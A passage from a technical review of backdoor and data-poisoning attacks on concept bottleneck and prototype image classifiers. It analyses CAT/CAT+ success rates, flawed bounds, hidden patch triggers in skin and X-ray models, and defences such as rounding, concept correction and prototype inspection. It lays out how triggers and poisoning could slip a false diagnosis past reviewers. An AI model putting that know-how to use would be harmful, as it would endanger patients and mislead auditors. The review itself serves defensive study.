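|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black wing | −2.1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hooked bill | −1.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| White belly | 1.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Long tail | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Crest | −0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total for "tern" | | −2.1 | −2.2 | 1.8 |

The CAT trigger barely changes the total, so a model trained on clean records would still reject "tern". If a model accepts it, the backdoor is responsible. The CAT+ trigger replaces a crow's features with a tern's, which raises the total from −2.1 to 1.8 even without a backdoor. A test of CAT+ must therefore compare the model with a clean one, to separate the effect of the poisoning from the ordinary effect of the concepts.

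### Results with the trigger written into the concept layer

In the main experiments, Lai and colleagues ran each test image through the first stage, replaced some of the resulting concept scores with the trigger, and gave the edited scores to the second stage. The attack success rate is the share of test images from other classes that the model then assigned to the target class.

An outside attacker cannot edit the concept scores directly, because showing the model a photograph or a real object gives no access to the numbers inside it. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up does not fully reflect real conditions. An insider who could edit the scores in a running system could probably also change the final prediction without a backdoor. The success rates therefore measure how strongly the second stage has learned the trigger, and a real attack would first have to produce the triggering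 concept scores from an image.

The trigger consisted of 20 of the 116 concepts in the bird models and 17 of the 85 in the animal models. The animal models used Animals with Attributes, a collection of 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal. Before the attack, clean accuracy was 80.70% on birds and 84.68% on animals.

| Images and poisoning rate | Clean accuracy, CAT | Clean accuracy, CAT+ | Success, random concepts | Success, CAT | Success, CAT+ |
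|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, 2% | 80.39% | 80.26% | 0.36% | 24.36% | 77.65% |
| Birds, 5% | 78.22% | 78.82% | 1.27% | 35.90% | 87.51% |
| Birds, 10% | 75.03% | 75.53% | 5.78% | 59.28% | 93.01% |
| Animals, 2% | 83.00% | 82.87% | 1.58% | 31.43% | 25.32% |
| Animals, 5% | 80.87% | 80.62% | 2.76% | 50.03% | 45.37% |
| Animals, 10% | 76.13% | 76.99% | 8.96% | 64.80% | 65.32% |

The highest success rate is 93.01%, for CAT+ on bird images, but that attack lowers clean accuracy by about five percentage points. A client who knew what accuracy to expect might notice the drop. At a poisoning rate of 2%, CAT+ still succeeds on 77.65% of the bird images, and clean accuracy falls by less than half a percentage point.

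Triggers made of randomly chosen concepts mostly failed, although they used just as many altered examples. Lai and colleagues conclude that the choice of concepts is critical. This is a little surprising, since a model should easily learn a link between 20 fixed values and one class, whichever concepts supply the values. Joint training may explain the failures if the second stage rarely receives the altered values. In their tests on birds, choosing the concepts that vary most gave a success rate of 12.65%, while choosing those that most influence the target class gave 76.45%. This fits the idea that CAT+ succeeds partly by picking influential concepts.

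The study reports no test of the same trigger on an unpoisoned model, so it is hard to tell how much of the CAT+ result comes from the backdoor. At the lowest poisoning rate, with 1% of the bird data altered and 20 trigger concepts, CAT succeeded on 6.89% of images and CAT+ on 57.70%. Most of CAT's rise to 59.28% as the poisoning rate increased must come from the poisoning. Poisoning also accounts for CAT+'s rise from 57.70% to 93.01%, but some of its success at the lowest rate might also occur in a clean model.

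*When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (Sridhar, 2026) offers some evidence that clean models can respond in this way. Sridhar trained unpoisoned concept models on 15 bird species and calculated the smallest change to the concept scores that would alter a prediction. The scores lie between 0 and 1, and the change had a length of only 0.46, equivalent to moving 20 scores by about 0.1 each. By comparison, turning 20 concepts from "no" to "yes" is a change of length $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5. The comparison is loose because Sridhar computed a separate change for each image, while CAT+ applies one fixed trigger to every image. The work is also a preprint by a single independent researcher.

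### Other targets and datasets

The main table covers only one target species. Lai and colleagues repeated the bird experiment with 50 different targets at a poisoning rate of 10%, and CAT+'s success rate ranged from 0.03% to 95.11% depending on the target. The average was 34% and the median was about 23%. The rate exceeded 90% for only two species, one of which is the species used in the main table.

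CAT averaged 31% over the same 50 targets, and CAT+ beat it on only 26 of them. The large advantage of CAT+ in the main table therefore comes mostly from the choice of species. An attacker who could try both methods and keep the better one for each target would average about 47%. That rate is still serious, but an attacker usually wants a specific error, such as "benign" for a melanoma, and couldn't switch to whichever class worked best.

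Lai and colleagues attribute the attack's higher success rate on birds than on animals to the larger number of detailed bird concepts, and suggest that finer explanations may give attackers more opportunities. Their evidence is weak. They compare 312 bird concepts with 85 animal concepts, but their bird models used only 116. They also compare only one target class from each dataset. With another animal target class, CAT+ succeeded on 79.13% of images, far above its average on birds.

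The attack's success also varies with the number of trigger concepts, but it does not rise steadily. With 10% of the bird data altered, CAT+ succeeded on 26.65% of images with two trigger concepts, 50.78% with ten, 39.37% with fifteen and 93.01% with twenty. The tables give single values without a spread over repeated runs. For 5% poisoning and 20 trigger concepts, the main table gives success rates of 35.90% for CAT and 87.51% for CAT+, while a separate defence experiment with the same settings gives starting rates of 44.66% and 89.68%. Differences of several percentage points between settings may therefore be due to chance.

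CAT+ also worked with a vision transformer as the encoder. It reached 72.05% on birds, while clean accuracy fell from 87.30% to 81.48%. Further tests used a collection of images of animals, electronics, fruit and vehicles. Only 20 images per class had concept labels, so the researchers labelled the rest at random according to how common each concept was in the class. The vehicle test was the closest of these to transport, though it only required naming the type of vehicle. CAT+ reached 90.57% on it with 12 trigger concepts, and clean accuracy fell from 84.30% to 78.71%.

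Several figures in the text on this collection do not match the tables. Lai and colleagues write that CAT+ reached 93.82% on animals and 84.56% on electronics, but the highest values in the tables for those cases are 79.67% and 75.52%. The two higher figures were probably copied from the table for plain CAT on fruit, where both appear. The main bird and animal results match between the text and the tables.

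In a small medical concept model, such as the ten-concept knee model of Koh and colleagues, a trigger might consist of two or three findings that some real patients have. The backdoor would then activate for those patients without anyone altering their X-rays. Such patients would also appear in the hospital's test data, where the errors could reveal the backdoor unless the combination was rare. This scenario is an inference. Lai and colleagues outline a version of CAT+ for concepts with more than two values, such as graded findings, but report no results for it.

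### A bound that the results contradict

Lai and colleagues also state a theoretical limit on the damage. If $p$ is the poisoning rate and $\Delta Acc$ is the average loss of accuracy on an input with the trigger, they claim that

$$Acc_{\text{without trigger}} - Acc_{\text{with trigger}} \le p \cdot \Delta Acc.$$

Since $\Delta Acc$ cannot exceed 100 percentage points, the formula should limit the drop in accuracy to 10 points at a poisoning rate of 10%. But CAT+ sent 93.01% of the triggered bird images to the wrong class, so the model classified at most 6.99% of them correctly. Its clean accuracy was 75.53%, so the drop was at least 68 points. At a poisoning rate of 2%, the limit is 2 points, but the drop was at least 57.

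The derivation uses the share of altered training examples where it should use the share of test images that carry the trigger, which is 100% in this experiment. A second formula, for the minimum success rate, gives an impossible 280% with the same numbers. These mistakes don't affect the measured success rates, but they mean a defender can't rely on the derivation to conclude that a low poisoning rate keeps the damage small.

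### From a photograph to the trigger

An outside attacker has to alter the image so that the first stage produces the trigger's concept scores. Lai and colleagues' method, Image2Trigger_c, trains a separate network to do this by changing each photograph slightly. The training objective rewards concept scores close to the trigger and penalises visible differences from the original.

On the full bird test set, with 20 trigger concepts and 10% of the training data poisoned, the model assigned 53.29% of the altered photographs to the target class. The alterations were small, with a reported signal-to-noise ratio of 32.4 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of about 6 of 255 brightness levels per pixel.

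This attacker needs the backdoored model or a close copy of it, as well as access to the training data, because the altering network learns from that model's concept scores. An annotation company that only supplied labels would not normally have the model or a copy.

The study reports no control with a clean model, so the 53.29% may not be due to the backdoor. Adversarial examples are also made by computing small changes for each photograph, and they work on unpoisoned models. Raman (2025), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, found that in many concept models, changes to irrelevant parts of the input affect the concept predictions. An attacker might therefore push a clean model's concept scores towards the CAT+ trigger, which could then favour the target class by itself.

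The researchers could determine whether the backdoor was responsible by giving the same altered photographs to an unpoisoned model and by training a second altering network against that model. The backdoor would be responsible if almost none of the photographs reached the target class, whereas the poisoning would have added little if about half still did.

The two versions of the study also differ on which attack produced the figure. In the 2026 version, 53.29% is the result for CAT+, down from 93.01% with the trigger written into the concept layer. In the preprint, Lai and colleagues give the same 53.29% for plain CAT, down from 59.28%, and call the experiment "merely an initial demo". The number of trigger concepts and the poisoning rate are the same in both. One description is probably wrong, and the difference matters because the step from photograph to concepts lowers the result by about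 6 percentage points in the preprint and about 40 in the 2026 version.

### Whether people could spot the altered concepts

Lai and colleagues also tested whether a reader could recognise the trigger in a list of concept values. They mixed 30 poisoned bird samples with 30 clean ones and asked three computer vision experts to identify the poisoned ones. They gave GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model that accepts images, the same task three times.

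They summarise the results with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged samples that really are poisoned) with recall (the share of poisoned samples that the reader flagged):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

A reader who labels every sample as poisoned gets a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.667 without any skill. The counts in the table follow from the published precision and recall.

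| Reader | Poisoned samples flagged, of 30 | Clean samples flagged, of 30 | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 30 | 29 | 0.517 | 0.674 |
| Expert 2 | 8 | 9 | 0.483 | 0.340 |
| Expert 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.483 | 0.061 |
| GPT-4V, first run | 26 | 30 | 0.433 | 0.605 |
| GPT-4V, second run | 28 | 30 | 0.467 | 0.636 |
| GPT-4V, third run | 29 | 30 | 0.483 | 0.652 |
| Flagging everything | 30 | 30 | 0.500 | 0.667 |

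The first expert's score looks better because that expert flagged 59 of the 60 samples. The third expert flagged only three. GPT-4V flagged every clean sample in all three runs. Accuracy stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing, so nobody could tell the two groups apart. The F1 scores varied widely because some readers flagged samples more readily than others.

This supports the claim that the trigger is hard to see in a list of 116 values, at least for these readers. The third expert looked for concepts that do not normally occur together and found only minor irregularities. The first complained that many of the ordinary records seemed wrong too. Koh and colleagues had removed much of this noise by giving all birds of a species the same concept values. Lai and colleagues kept the differences between individual birds, which makes altered values easier to hide.

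The test was harder than a real audit in one respect, because the experts were told to avoid relying on the photographs and class labels. Comparing the records with the photographs is the obvious way to check them. In the crow example, the altered record lists a crest that the photograph doesn't show. A bird expert who compared the two could find the error without knowing about backdoors, and a radiologist could do the same with a bone spur. Checking 116 concepts for thousands of images would take a long time, but checking ten findings on a sample of X-rays is feasible. Lai and colleagues did not test either kind of audit.

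## Can an image trigger pass through a concept bottleneck unseen?

Baniecki and Biecek suggested that a backdoor would be much easier to discover in a concept bottleneck model than in a PIP-Net, because a reader can compare the named concepts with the image and notice, for example, that the model reports no bone spur when the X-ray shows one. They also argued that a fixed list of concepts leaves a network less room to learn shortcuts, or at least gives the shortcuts names. They tested neither claim. CAT doesn't settle the question, because it plants a concept-level trigger and leaves the training photographs unchanged.

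Their conjecture concerns image-level triggers, such as a patch in the corner. Whether a patch can change the diagnosis without changing any named concept depends mostly on how the developer trained the model's two stages. The claims below about each training scheme are inferred from the architecture unless a named experiment supports them.

### Training the two stages separately

Suppose a clinic adds a patch to some photographs of malignant lesions and relabels them as benign, but leaves their concept values correct. This attack should fail under independent training. The first stage learns only from images and concept values, and a lesion with an irregular border is still recorded as having one when a patch is beside it, so nothing in the training data rewards responding to the patch. The second stage learns from recorded concept values and class labels, neither of which records the patch,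 so the false labels act as ordinary label noise. If 5% of the lesions with a certain set of findings carry a false "benign" label, the second stage will estimate a 95% chance of malignancy for that set instead of 100%, whether or not a patch is present.

There are two exceptions. First, if only four lesions in the data have some rare combination of findings and the clinic relabels three of them, the second stage may learn to call that combination benign, which makes the combination the trigger instead of the patch. Second, if the developer started from a downloaded encoder that already responds to the patch, training on clean images and correct concept values may not remove that response.

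The answer is less clear for sequential training, because the second stage learns from the first stage's scores. Those scores depend on the whole image, so a patch could happen to change them slightly, and the second stage could learn to link that change to the false labels. The training objective wouldn't make the change any larger, so this attack would probably be weak.

### Changing the named findings

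An attacker who also controls the concept labels can train the first stage to respond to the patch. The attacker labels malignant lesions with the patch "irregular border: no", and the trained model then reports no irregular border whenever the patch is present. This could work under all three training schemes. This attack also best fits Baniecki and Biecek's conjecture, because the model displays a false statement about the photograph.

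A dermatologist could still miss the attack because the false findings support the false diagnosis, as in a red herring attack on PIP-Net. The explanation is internally consistent but doesn't match the image, so only a doctor who checks the findings against the photograph would notice.

The patch never appears in the model's explanation, because each concept score comes with a name and no picture. A developer can add heat maps of the pixels behind each score, but these may not help. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues found that the map for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird and the map for "leg colour" missed the leg. They saw this with both joint and independent training, and suspected that existing heat-map methods are poorly suited to concept models. In *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*,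 Sinha and Zhang (2025) report that models still gave a concept a score when researchers masked the part of the image that showed it, which is another sign that scores are loosely tied to the parts they name.

### Training both stages together

In joint training, the error on the class label also updates the first stage. An attacker who alters only images and class labels can therefore train the first stage to shift its scores slightly when the patch is present, and train the second stage to respond to that shift.

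A hypothetical model for skin lesions shows how little has to change. It computes a weighted sum of four concept scores, subtracts 3, and predicts "malignant" if the result is positive. A concept counts as present if its score is above 0.5.

| Concept | Weight for "malignant" | Score without patch | Score with patch | Rounded score, either image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular border | 3 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 1 |
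| Asymmetry | 2 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 1 |
| Several colours | 2 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Regular pigment network | −2 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Result after subtracting 3 | | 0.80 | −0.55 | 2.00 |

The patch lowers the probability of malignancy from 69% to 37% and flips the diagnosis, but no concept score crosses 0.5. A screen that lists each concept as present or absent would therefore look the same with and without the patch. If the model rounds its concept scores to 0 or 1 before the second stage, the patch has no effect, and both images get a result of 2, which corresponds to an 88% probability of malignancy.

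Such a shift can improve the usual training objective even if the trainer is honest. Suppose the true concept values are 1, 1, 0 and 0, the false class label is "benign", and class and concept errors are both measured as the negative logarithm of the probability given to the recorded answer. For this image, the shift reduces the class error by 0.72 and increases the summed concept error by 0.47. With a concept weight $\lambda$ of 1, the total error falls by 0.24. Margeloiu and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.01$ for their bird models, which makes the contribution of the concept error almost negligible.

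With more concepts, each score has to move less. If no score changes by more than $\delta$, the second stage's result can change by at most

$$\delta \sum_j |w_j|,$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of concept $j$. The patch changed the result by 1.35. The four weights in the table add up to 9 in absolute value, so at least one score had to move by 0.15 or more. With 112 concepts and an average absolute weight of 1, a change of 0.012 in each score would be enough. Even a reader who saw the exact numbers would hardly notice 0.71 becoming 0.70.

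Some models allow scores outside the range 0 to 1. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 works on concept models, notes that continuous scores can in principle take any real value. If such a model displays its scores as probabilities, a score of 4 appears as 98.2% and a score of 7 as 99.9%. A doctor would read both as "present", although at a weight of 1 their contributions to the second stage differ by 3.

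Rounding closes this route, but the patch can still push a score across the rounding threshold. If the score for an irregular border is 0.52 without the patch and 0.48 with it, the rounded score changes from 1 to 0, the result falls from 2 to −1, and the diagnosis flips. A named finding has then changed too, which a careful reader can check. A model trained jointly with rounded scores might also encode the patch as an odd combination of unimportant concepts. Ten yes-or-no concepts allow 1,024 combinations, many of which never occur in real patients.

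A client can round a finished model's scores without knowing how the supplier trained it, and can then investigate the images whose diagnosis changes. The diagnosis will also change for some clean images with borderline scores, so the client would first have to measure how often that happens.

### Extra information in real concept scores

The example depends on concept leakage. Sinha and Zhang report that Mahinpei and colleagues identified this problem in 2021 and found substantial leakage under joint training even when they explicitly decorrelated the concepts.

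The single-concept test by Margeloiu and colleagues indicates how much information one concept score can carry. They ran it on the knee X-rays for each of the ten concepts and compared the results with those from a second stage that received the concept's true value. The table gives the root mean squared error on the severity grade.

| Input to the second stage | Error with one concept | Error with all ten |
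|---|---|---|
| Scores from joint training | 0.44 to 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Scores from sequential training | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Scores from independent training | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.59 to 0.80 | 0.16 |

A jointly trained model with one concept did almost as well as one with all ten. When that concept was the tenth, the model's error was 0.44, while predicting from the concept's true value gave an error of 0.80. The model's score for the concept must therefore have contained a great deal of information about disease severity beyond the finding it was named for. A network that can encode a severity grade in a score labelled with a single finding can presumably also encode one bit recording whether a patch is present.

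The sequential scores gave a slightly lower error than the true values for nine of the ten concepts, although Margeloiu and colleagues describe the sequential and independent models as similar to the model with true values. The sequential scores probably also contained a little extra information, even though nothing in the training encouraged it. A backdoor could use this kind of accidental information in sequential training.

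*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025, accepted for the 2026 ICLR conference) traces the problem to the training requirements. An ordinary concept model must be able to predict each concept from its own part of the representation, but that part may also contain anything else. The paper's "minimal" concept models add the reverse requirement that the representation be predictable from the concept. In the skin example, the true value "irregular border: yes" would then correspond to roughly one score, and a drop from 0.70 to 0.55 whenever a patch appeared would count as an error. This should make it harder for an attacker to plant a hidden trigger by altering images and labels, but it doesn't protect against a trainer who leaves the requirement out.

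The vulnerable designs are common. Knab and colleagues found that continuous scores clearly dominate the literature and that joint training is among the most widely used schemes. They report that continuous scores are more prone to leakage than discrete ones, and that there is no standard way to measure it.

Some researchers defend leakage, because a list of concepts seldom contains everything needed for the task. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, calls leakage benign under certain conditions. One of these, sufficiency, is

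$$I(Y;R\mid C) \approx I(Y;X\mid C).$$

Here $X$ is the image, $C$ the true concepts, $Y$ the label and $R$ the representation that the second stage receives. Mutual information, $I$, measures how much information one quantity gives about another. The representation should therefore carry all the information about the label that is in the image but not in the concepts.

On poisoned data, the trigger is part of what the image reveals. Suppose there are two classes and the concepts fully determine the true label, so that clean images add nothing. An attacker now adds a patch to a random share $q$ of the images and reverses their labels. The concepts alone leave an uncertainty about the recorded label of

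$$h(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q),$$

and the patch removes all of it. With $q$ at 5%, the right-hand side of the sufficiency condition rises from 0 to 0.29 bits. A model that satisfies the condition on this data must pass on those 0.29 bits, and they consist entirely of information about the trigger. Leakage that is benign on honest data may therefore be how a backdoor works on poisoned data. This consequence follows from the definition and is not a reported result.

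### Side channels and machine-made concepts

Some models are designed to let information bypass the named concepts. In a hybrid concept model, the first stage produces unnamed values as well as concept scores, and the second stage uses both. Developers add this extra route, called a side channel or residual pathway, to recover accuracy when the concept list is incomplete.

A side channel makes the attack easy. In the skin example, the side channel could contribute −1.35 whenever the patch was present, flipping the diagnosis while all four concept scores stayed the same. Rounding the concept scores would not stop a side channel that contributed −3, which would outweigh the rounded result of 2. Training the concepts separately would not help either, because the side channel has to learn from the class labels, including the false ones. If the second stage is a weighted sum, the model can at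 least show how much of each result came from the side channel, and a doctor could distrust diagnoses that depend mainly on it.

Other designs add unsupervised concepts, which the network learns without concept labels. Someone has to work out what these concepts mean, usually by looking at the images that activate them. As with PIP-Net's pictures, this does not reveal the trigger if the viewer's images do not contain it. Concept embedding models represent each concept by a vector instead of a single number, which leaves more room for extra information. Baniecki and Biecek named these models among the likely targets for more sophisticated attacks.

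In some concept bottleneck models, a large language model proposes the concepts, and an image-and-text model such as CLIP scores how well each one fits an image. Knab and colleagues describe a shift towards this approach, which spares developers the cost of annotation. It also means that no annotator can tamper with the concept labels, but developers have to trust the image-and-text model instead. If that model has a backdoor, a patch could distort the concept scores both in the training data and in later use. The two sets of scores would agree with each other, and no person would have checked either. A doctor could still compare the named concepts with the image, but the list may be long and may include concepts that a doctor would not normally look for.

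### Fragile concepts in models without a backdoor

Comparing concepts with the image works as a test for backdoors only if the concepts are otherwise reliable. In *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-Based Models*, Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2023) made adversarial examples from 500 test images in each of three datasets. They tried to change the concepts while keeping the predicted class, which is the reverse of what a hidden trigger is meant to do. In the erasure attack, they tried to remove concepts that the model had detected. For knee X-rays, where concepts have graded values, they counted a change of more than 2 as a success.

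| Images | Joint training | Sequential training | Joint training with their defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 67% | 44% | 22% |
| Birds | 66% | 56% | 32% |
| Knee X-rays | 62% | 54% | 5% |

On all three collections, concepts were easier to erase after joint training than after sequential training. Sinha and colleagues expected this, because joint training is more likely to tie concepts to the class through irrelevant features. But when they tried to erase and add concepts at once on the knee X-rays, the average concept value moved more with sequential training (1.06) than with joint training (0.57).

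Their defence trains the model on images altered to maximise the concept error, labelled with the correct concept values. This might also weaken the model's response to a small patch, but they did not test it on a planted trigger. The attack results mean that a false finding on a hospital's screen does not prove that the model has a backdoor, since an attacker can also cause false findings in a clean model.

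Sridhar also proposed SPECTRA, a defence against small changes in the concept scores. It adds a training term that rewards a model for needing a larger change in its scores before the prediction flips. In principle this would help against small hidden shifts. The patch in the skin example moved the four scores by a combined distance of only 0.31, and Sridhar's undefended bird model needed an average change of 0.46 to flip its prediction.

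The headline result is not credible, however. Sridhar reports that SPECTRA raised the necessary distance from 0.46 to over 4,200 with an accuracy loss of at most 2.2 percentage points. The model has 312 scores between 0 and 1, so two sets of scores can be at most

$$\sqrt{312} \approx 17.7$$

apart. As long as the model assigns two images to different species, replacing the scores of one image with those of the other changes the prediction, so the smallest sufficient change can never exceed 17.7. Sridhar calls the reported figure a relative norm but does not define the term.

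The claim also combines results from different models. The model with a value of 4,249.58 had an accuracy of 61.6%, compared with 72.2% without the defence. The model that lost about two points of accuracy had a value of 14.30. A milder setting raised the distance from 0.46 to 0.84, with an accuracy of 73.3%. This gain is more believable, though Sridhar did not test the setting against a trigger.

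### Correcting the concepts by hand

Intervening on the concept scores could be a simple test for a hidden trigger. If a doctor replaces all the scores in a pure bottleneck with correct values, nothing from the image reaches the second stage, and the patch loses its effect.

In the skin example, the screen for the image with the patch correctly lists an irregular border and asymmetry as present and the other two concepts as absent, so the doctor has nothing to correct. But if the doctor confirms these findings and the software enters them as 1, 1, 0 and 0, the result rises from −0.55 to 2 and the diagnosis changes from benign to malignant. If confirming the listed findings changes a diagnosis, that diagnosis must have depended on something else in the scores.

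Clean models with leakage can fail this test too. Koh and colleagues found that a joint model with a very small $\lambda$ got slightly worse when it received the correct concepts. Knab and colleagues warn that sequential models can also respond oddly, because users do not know which scores the second stage was trained on. If those scores were around 0.7 for "present", a value of 1 may be outside the training range. A hospital would therefore need to know how often confirming the concepts changes the diagnosis on ordinary images before treating a change as suspicious.

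Doctors will usually check only some of the concepts. In the example, confirming any one of the border, the asymmetry or the absence of a regular network restores "malignant", but confirming the absence of several colours lowers the result further, from −0.55 to −1.05. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, study corrections that are individually right but make the prediction worse. They prove that this harm can be arbitrarily large however close a model comes to sufficiency, even if it fully meets the other main condition for benign leakage. They also found more harm in models with incomplete concept lists, and reduced it with a training term that penalises any increase in error as a user corrects more concepts. Fewer harmful corrections in clean models would mean fewer false alarms in a backdoor test.

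The test can fail completely if the model has a side channel. Verghese and colleagues keep the side channel fixed while the user corrects the concepts, so the patch's effect on it remains. If that effect contributes −3, the skin model still predicts "benign" after the doctor has confirmed every finding. The diagnosis then contradicts the findings, which ought to raise suspicion, but developers add side channels because the listed findings are incomplete, so the doctor may assume that the model has detected something outside the list.

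If the attacker altered the concept labels, correcting the model's concepts protects the patient but may hide the attack. The doctor sees that the model missed an irregular border, enters it, and gets the right diagnosis. The model's error looks like an ordinary mistake. To detect the attack, a hospital would have to record corrections and check whether they cluster on images with the same mark.

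### The missing experiment

None of these researchers report an experiment that directly tests Baniecki and Biecek's conjecture. Lai and colleagues came closest by altering photographs to produce CAT's trigger, but they computed a separate change for each photograph and had planted the backdoor through the concept labels.

To test this directly, researchers could add one fixed patch to medical training images and alter either the class labels alone or the concept labels as well. They would train models under each of the three schemes, with continuous and rounded scores, and with and without a side channel. They would then measure how often the patch changes each model's diagnosis, how often it does so without changing a displayed concept, and how often it changes a clean model's diagnosis. For the successful attacks, radiologists could compare the listed findings with the X-rays and correct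 any they thought were wrong.

Judging from the architecture, class-label poisoning will probably mostly fail when the concept and label predictors are trained independently, but succeed unseen when they are trained jointly with continuous concept scores. If it also failed under joint training, ordinary concept supervision would be a better defence than the leakage results imply.

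## When have prototypes or concepts exposed a false cue?

Reading prototypes and concepts has helped researchers catch many shortcuts, the accidental cues that most resemble backdoors. But no one has yet tested whether radiologists would catch a planted patch by reading a concept model's findings.

### Marks beside skin lesions and on X-rays

In *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net*, Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues (2023) trained PIP-Nets on two public collections and on two sets of X-rays from a Dutch hospital. They chose one public collection, the ISIC skin photographs, because it has a known shortcut. Half of the benign lesions have a coloured calibration patch beside them, and none of the malignant ones do. A network can therefore classify those benign images correctly without using the lesion.

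To find the prototypes that respond to the patches, the researchers used existing masks that outline each patch. They counted a prototype as patch-related if at least 20% of the places where the network found it overlapped a mask, and 43 prototypes qualified. They then pasted patches into the malignant test images and measured accuracy before and after setting those prototypes' weights to zero, without retraining the network.

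| Test images | Correct, original network | Correct, patch prototypes disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, with a patch | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Malignant, without a patch | 67.0% | 69.3% |
| Malignant, with a patch pasted in | 9.1% | 65.7% |
| Whole original test set | 94.1% | 93.5% |

The pasted patch turned at least 86% of the correct "malignant" predictions into "benign". Baniecki and Biecek's disguised triggers changed predictions on skin photographs about as often, but nobody had planted a backdoor in the network tested here. Disabling the prototypes removed nearly all of the patch's effect. The repaired network scored slightly lower on the ordinary accuracy test, so that test would have favoured the unrepaired one.

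The masks existed only because earlier researchers already knew about the patches. Nauta and colleagues say that a person could have sorted the prototypes by eye, since the network used only 119, but they did not test this on the skin data.

The hip X-rays are better evidence that inspection can reveal something unexpected. When the researchers looked through the prototypes, they noticed that 20 of the 42 that counted towards "fracture" responded only to one particular view of the hip. The hospital takes that view in the emergency room when a patient cannot move, and such patients often have a broken hip. With these prototypes disabled, the network abstained on about half of the images with that view, giving them zero scores, because it had been classifying them by the view alone.

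The researchers found several faults in the data in the same way. One prototype for ankle fractures showed plaster casts and splints, which come from follow-up visits that the hospital had meant to exclude. In the public bone X-rays, some prototypes for "normal" showed rotated text, and a prototype for metal implants led the researchers to an image wrongly labelled "normal". PIP-Net's first stage, which uses no labels, also produced a prototype for text in the upper right corner of a few hip images. So a visible mark, such as a backdoor trigger, can get a prototype before the network learns to link it to a diagnosis.

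Other medical networks have relied on similar shortcuts. Nauta and colleagues cite COVID-19 detectors that used arrows, markers and image edges in chest X-rays, and networks that predicted hip fractures from information about the patient and the hospital's procedures.

Inspecting prototypes is useful only if the network works. *MedicalPatchNet* tested PIP-Net on chest X-rays and found that it gave meaningful predictions for only two of 14 labels, "no finding" and "support devices". This was a single attempt, on a task where one image can have several labels, but it suggests that the results on bones and skin may not extend to all of radiology.

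It is also unclear how much this success depends on built-in explanations. In *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues found comparable faults using ordinary networks. They measured how much each internal feature contributed to a prediction, grouped the predictions of each class by these contributions, and examined a typical example from each group. In ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, they found that the networks recognised some dogs partly by tennis balls, and that some buses were labelled as passenger cars.

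### Tracing a prototype's score back to pixels

*This looks More Like that* (Gautam, Höhne and colleagues, 2023) introduced Prototypical Relevance Propagation (PRP) to find the pixels behind a ProtoPNet match, because the ordinary heat map does not identify them. PRP starts from a prototype's similarity score and works backwards through the network, dividing the score among the inputs that produced it.

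It first assigns the whole score to the best-matching cell of the grid. Next it divides the score among that cell's 128 channels, giving more to channels whose values are close to the prototype's. If $d_c$ is the squared difference in channel $c$, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant, that channel's share is

$$\frac{1/(d_c+\epsilon)}{\sum_k 1/(d_k+\epsilon)}.$$

If there were only two channels, with squared differences of 0.01 and 0.04, they would receive about 80% and 20% of the score, so a score of 5.0 would split into 4.0 and 1.0. PRP then moves down one layer at a time, dividing each neuron's share among the neurons below it in proportion to their positive contributions, until it reaches the pixels. Producing one map takes about 0.7 seconds.

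In photographs of horses, some with a photographer's watermark, the ordinary heat map for one prototype covered both the grass and the text in a corner, while the PRP map picked out the text. In a more systematic test, the researchers added pixels from a stop sign to a random image, starting with those each method ranked most relevant. Prototype scores rose faster with PRP's ranking, which suggests that PRP better identifies the decisive pixels.

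### A backdoor in a traffic-sign network

Gautam and colleagues also added a yellow square, resembling a sticky note, to images of road signs from video recorded by a moving car. In some versions of the training data, the square appeared on correctly labelled stop signs, as an accidental cue might. In another, they planted a backdoor by adding the square to 15% of the stop signs and labelling those signs as speed limits. This directly tested a prototype network against a backdoor on road signs, though not in a vehicle.

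The researchers trained ProtoPNets on each version, removed the prototypes that seemed to show the square, and then retrained the last layer on the same data. The table gives the accuracy on stop signs.

| Training data | Test signs | Original | Prototypes removed | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square on all stop signs | with square | 100% | 21.6% | 88.8% |
| Square on all stop signs | without square | 6.5% | 38.2% | 38.2% |
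| Square on half of stop signs | with square | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Square on half of stop signs | without square | 94.6% | 93.0% | 94.5% |
| Backdoor | with square | 1.0% | 6.5% | 2.5% |
| Backdoor | without square | 96.0% | 96.0% | 95.6% |

Inspection exposed the backdoor. One of the ten speed-limit prototypes showed the square, presumably because prototype projection had picked a patch from one of the mislabelled stop signs. Someone checking the prototypes would have had good reason to reject the network. But removing that prototype barely weakened the backdoor. PRP maps indicated that nearly all the speed-limit prototypes responded to the square, including those whose pictures showed ordinary speed-limit signs.

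The accidental cue was no easier to remove. When every stop sign had the square, no prototype showed it clearly, though two seemed to show part of it. Removing those two helped, but after the researchers retrained the last layer, the model used the square through the remaining prototypes.

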